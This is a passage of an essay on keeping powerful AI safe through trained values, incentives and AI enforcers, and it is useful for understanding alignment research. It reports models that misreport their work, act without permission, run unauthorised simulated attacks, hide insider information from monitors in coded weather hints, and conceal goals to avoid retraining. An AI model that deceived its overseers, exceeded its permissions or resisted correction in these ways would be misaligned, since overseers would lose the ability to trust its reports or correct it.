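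The disposition might be simpler as well. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, accepts that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but suggests developers could design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. An AI with those traits could have poor ideas about what makes a human life go well and still leave people to decide for themselves. Another suggestion is that an AI could preserve people's ability to achieve whatever they want, without having to learn what that is. A critic objected that the easiest way to increase someone's abilities might be to change the person beyond recognition. The proposer thought it would be easier for the AI to improve itself and act on the person's behalf.

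A rough disposition in enforcers is adequate against occasional mistreatment but much weaker against an AI that searches for exceptions. If enforcers overlook a random tenth of offences, the share of enforcers needed rises only from 20% to about 22%. But if they overlook one particular kind of offence, and other AI systems find out which, no number of enforcers will deter it.

### How well trained dispositions hold now

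Developers currently combine trained dispositions with controls that people operate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining model alignment with sandboxing (running models in closed environments), safeguards that block certain actions, and monitoring. The company imposes the penalties and restrictions, so AI systems don't have to police one another.

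Anthropic has put particular effort into training Claude's values, having it criticise its own answers against written principles and learn the ethical reasons for them. Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), a Chinese article about this research, reports that adding ethical reasons to training reduced misconduct from 22% to 3%, while the usual methods reduced it only to 15%. In two experiments with a related method, misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. These are the company's own results, reported second-hand, but the improvements are large.

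OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

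The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult work. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised limits and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. If persistence helps to sell a model but also leads it to exceed those limits, competition may keep rewarding the behaviour that developers are trying to train out.

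Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and train it further, rewarding the correct behaviour. It also quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Outside tests suggest the same thing. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw unauthorised simulated attacks in none of its runs with GPT-5.5, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards, however, and they may have recognised the simulation. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that by late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were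 telling Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control. OpenAI had nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra the week before, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not begin a general halt to releases.

A trained disposition can evidently improve a great deal under testing and then weaken in the next model. This is a reason to want something besides trained values, but it also counts against relying on the equilibrium instead, because the AIs enforcing it would come out of the same training. If a developer can't be sure that its next model will tell users the truth, it also can't be sure that the model will report another AI.

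### Could an AI end up slightly kind?

Perhaps imperfect training would be enough. People protect some animals that could never repay them, and one participant in a debate about AI and kindness estimates that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to weaker creatures. A very powerful AI might need to give up only a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive and comfortable.

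Sceptics think human kindness is too much of an accident to expect it from AI. Kind people had more children, presumably because they found allies more easily. But kindness, in the sense of adopting some of an ally's goals, is only one way to be a good ally. An agent can also build a reputation for honesty or have a mind that others can read, and training that rewards cooperation might produce those traits instead. An AI that did adopt others' goals might still differ from people in how long its patience lasted or which kinds of cheating it minded.

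Empathy may also depend on how human brains work. If people understand others using the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, imagining someone's pain can easily become painful. An AI built differently might predict that pain accurately without feeling any. And an AI that examined its own kindness might recognise it as a clumsy way of making alliances and replace it with a better one.

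These points are especially awkward for ozb's training environment, which is meant to make AI systems kind by recreating some of the conditions that may have made people kind.

Those who are more hopeful reply that developers needn't repeat evolution, because they could study how kindness works in people and build something that has the same effect. An AI that already valued people would also have reason to protect that value when it modified itself. Language models learn from human writing and are rewarded for treating users well, so they could become kind in different ways than humans did. It seems odd to conclude that kindness is rare if many separate accidents each made humans a little kinder.

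But a small concern for humans can lose to a larger concern for something else, just as people spend money on animal welfare and far more on eating animals. The form of the concern also matters. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that does want free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might preserve humanity only after editing it, as people might edit mosquitoes that kill children. They use these examples to illustrate their claim that many kinds of slight caring end badly, and don't predict any of them.

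The argument is strongest for an AI that tries to improve people's lives. Leaving people alone requires less understanding of what they want, though an AI must still care enough to do it.

Competition would remove a very small concern for people only slowly. An AI that gave up a millionth of its resources every period would be about 0.1% smaller after 1,000 periods than an otherwise identical rival that gave up nothing. But a concern that small wouldn't be enough at the beginning, while an AI has only the Earth to draw on. Leaving people enough land, energy and sunlight would then take a large share of the resources within its reach, far more than a millionth.

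People are also most able to fight back at the beginning. Incentives might therefore protect them while an AI must give up a lot to be kind, and the AI's values might protect them later, when it can be kind while giving up little and nobody can punish it anymore. For that to work, the AI must already have those values when the incentives fail.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank thought values and incentives support each other within people as well. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he argued that emotions can benefit people by committing them to act against their immediate interests. Someone prone to anger will pursue a cheat even when it isn't worth the trouble, so cheats pick other victims. Someone prone to guilt keeps promises that nobody could enforce, which makes them a valuable partner. This works only if others can recognise the emotion and it is hard to fake.

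An enforcer could benefit from something like anger. A purely calculating AI won't punish an offender if doing so lowers its own payoff by 1. An AI that values seeing the offender punished at 1.5 will, and if others know this, they will seldom offend. The trained value makes the threat credible, and because the threat deters offenders, the AI seldom has to take the loss from punishing them.

Values also reduce how much enforcement people need. In the earlier example of hidden enforcers, it took a 20% chance of punishment to deter a selfish AI from taking 2 from a person. If the person loses 2 and the AI weighs that loss half as much as its own gain, exploitation is worth only 1 to it, and a 10% chance is enough. This could halve the number of enforcers, even though the AI's concern for the person is too weak to prevent exploitation by itself.

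Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would have the emotions that support cooperation among people. People anticipate shame before they break a rule, and their feelings often show. AI systems may be able to fake their motives without these limits. The chapter describes a study in which researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, told it not to disclose the news, and allowed it to discuss the weather. When someone asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human reader would have missed the meaning, but another AI decoded the hint and changed its investment advice. An AI capable of this could presumably display remorse too, so people would need better evidence of its values than its own statements.

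Incentives might also weaken the values they are meant to support. If cooperation is the best strategy in every training exercise, an AI that cooperates out of self-interest earns the same reward as one that cares about its partner, so training does not favour the caring one. One forum writer worries that such exercises mostly teach reciprocity, which fails when the other party can no longer return the benefit, as would be the case for people dealing with a superintelligence.

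The writer's remedy is to include partners that can't return a favour, such as a silent turtle, and others that return only hostility, such as a fierce chihuahua. The turtle can't reward kindness, so developers would have to. An AI that noticed the rewards came from developers might learn to be kind to turtles only when a developer was watching.

The game experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because the models had finished training before they played. Anthropic's results give indirect reason to take it seriously. Training with ethical reasons reduced misconduct more than the usual methods did, which suggests that the reasons a model learns for behaving well affect how well that behaviour generalises.

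### When honesty must pay

Trained values may in turn depend on incentives. Cano argues in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment* that an AI won't be reliably aligned unless cooperating with its developers serves its goals at least as well as deceiving them.

Cano starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings apply to what the model does, and its internal goal may be different. If revealing that goal would lead developers to delete or retrain the model, it has reason to hide the goal and give the answers they want. Good behaviour is then weak evidence of what the model is trying to achieve, and it may stop once the model is powerful enough or the monitoring weakens.

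He compares this approach to blocking a river with a wall, where pressure builds until the water gets through. He would rather channel the water through a turbine, so that it keeps flowing downhill and produces power.

In practice, developers would first restrict a model that reported a risky tendency and test it further. They would reward it for admitting uncertainty and treat a voluntary disclosure of conflicting goals as a success. Cano does not claim that AI systems have moral rights. He also concedes that current systems may not be strategic enough for his analysis to apply, that safety limits must remain, and that no arrangement can guarantee honesty.

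Leniency would work only alongside effective tests for hidden goals. Suppose a model with a hidden goal gets a payoff of 100 if it reaches deployment undetected and 0 if developers catch it. If confessing leads to retraining, which is also worth 0 to the model, it will hide the goal however small its chance of success. If confessing instead leads to restrictions that leave it a payoff of 30, it will confess when its chance of staying hidden is below 30%. Developers would therefore need tests that catch more than 70% of hidden goals.

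They would also have to let the model keep the 30. If the extra testing always ended with developers training the goal away, a model that foresaw this would have no more reason to confess than before. But most developers want the information so that they can remove wrong goals. Cano's condition is easier to meet when the goal is harmless and takes few resources to satisfy, or when developers can compensate the model another way.

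His measures don't remove the need for training either. Rewards for disclosure are part of training, and a model might learn to make whatever confessions earn them. But his argument weakens the idea that developers could secure good values first and think about incentives later, because a model's incentives during training affect whether developers can tell what values it has.

### What would people get?

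If the equilibrium holds, AI systems keep the peace and trade with people because doing so serves their own interests. Foresight Institute argues that people then needn't worry about what the systems want, as long as the systems can get it only through voluntary cooperation. It would rather extend the rules that already let people with different aims cooperate than try to give one dominant AI the right aims.

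Voluntary trade leaves each side at least as well off as refusing would, so the minimum it guarantees depends on how each side would fare without the trade. Suppose a family earned 100 a year from its own land and work until AI systems outbid it for the land and did the work more cheaply. If the family can now get only 10 on its own, it will freely accept an offer of 11. It has then lost most of its income, even though nobody attacked or cheated it. The folk theorem allows the same result in repeated games.

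People who own assets might do very well. If the economy grew a hundredfold while humanity's share of it fell to 2%, people would have twice as much in total. But someone who owned nothing, and whose work no AI wanted, would depend on other people's generosity. Foresight Institute suggests that people could use AI and biotechnology to strengthen their position, and that AI systems might value humans for being different, much as people find animals interesting. But being interesting has given animals little security, and Foresight Institute blames their mistreatment on the lack of a framework for voluntary dealings between species.

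An AI that cared about people would help a sick child with nothing to offer in return, while an AI that only traded with people would have no reason to unless someone else paid. But an AI that cares in slightly the wrong way may interfere in people's lives for what it takes to be their own good. A trading partner can leave people to make their own mistakes, which is an advantage of peace without care, at least for those who can manage without help.

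Developers could train enforcers to demand more than peace for people, such as a minimum income or a fixed share of future growth. The enforcers would then need to know what people need, whose claims come first, and when an AI had cheated them of a fair share. The more the equilibrium is supposed to provide, the closer developers come to having to specify human values, which they had hoped to avoid.
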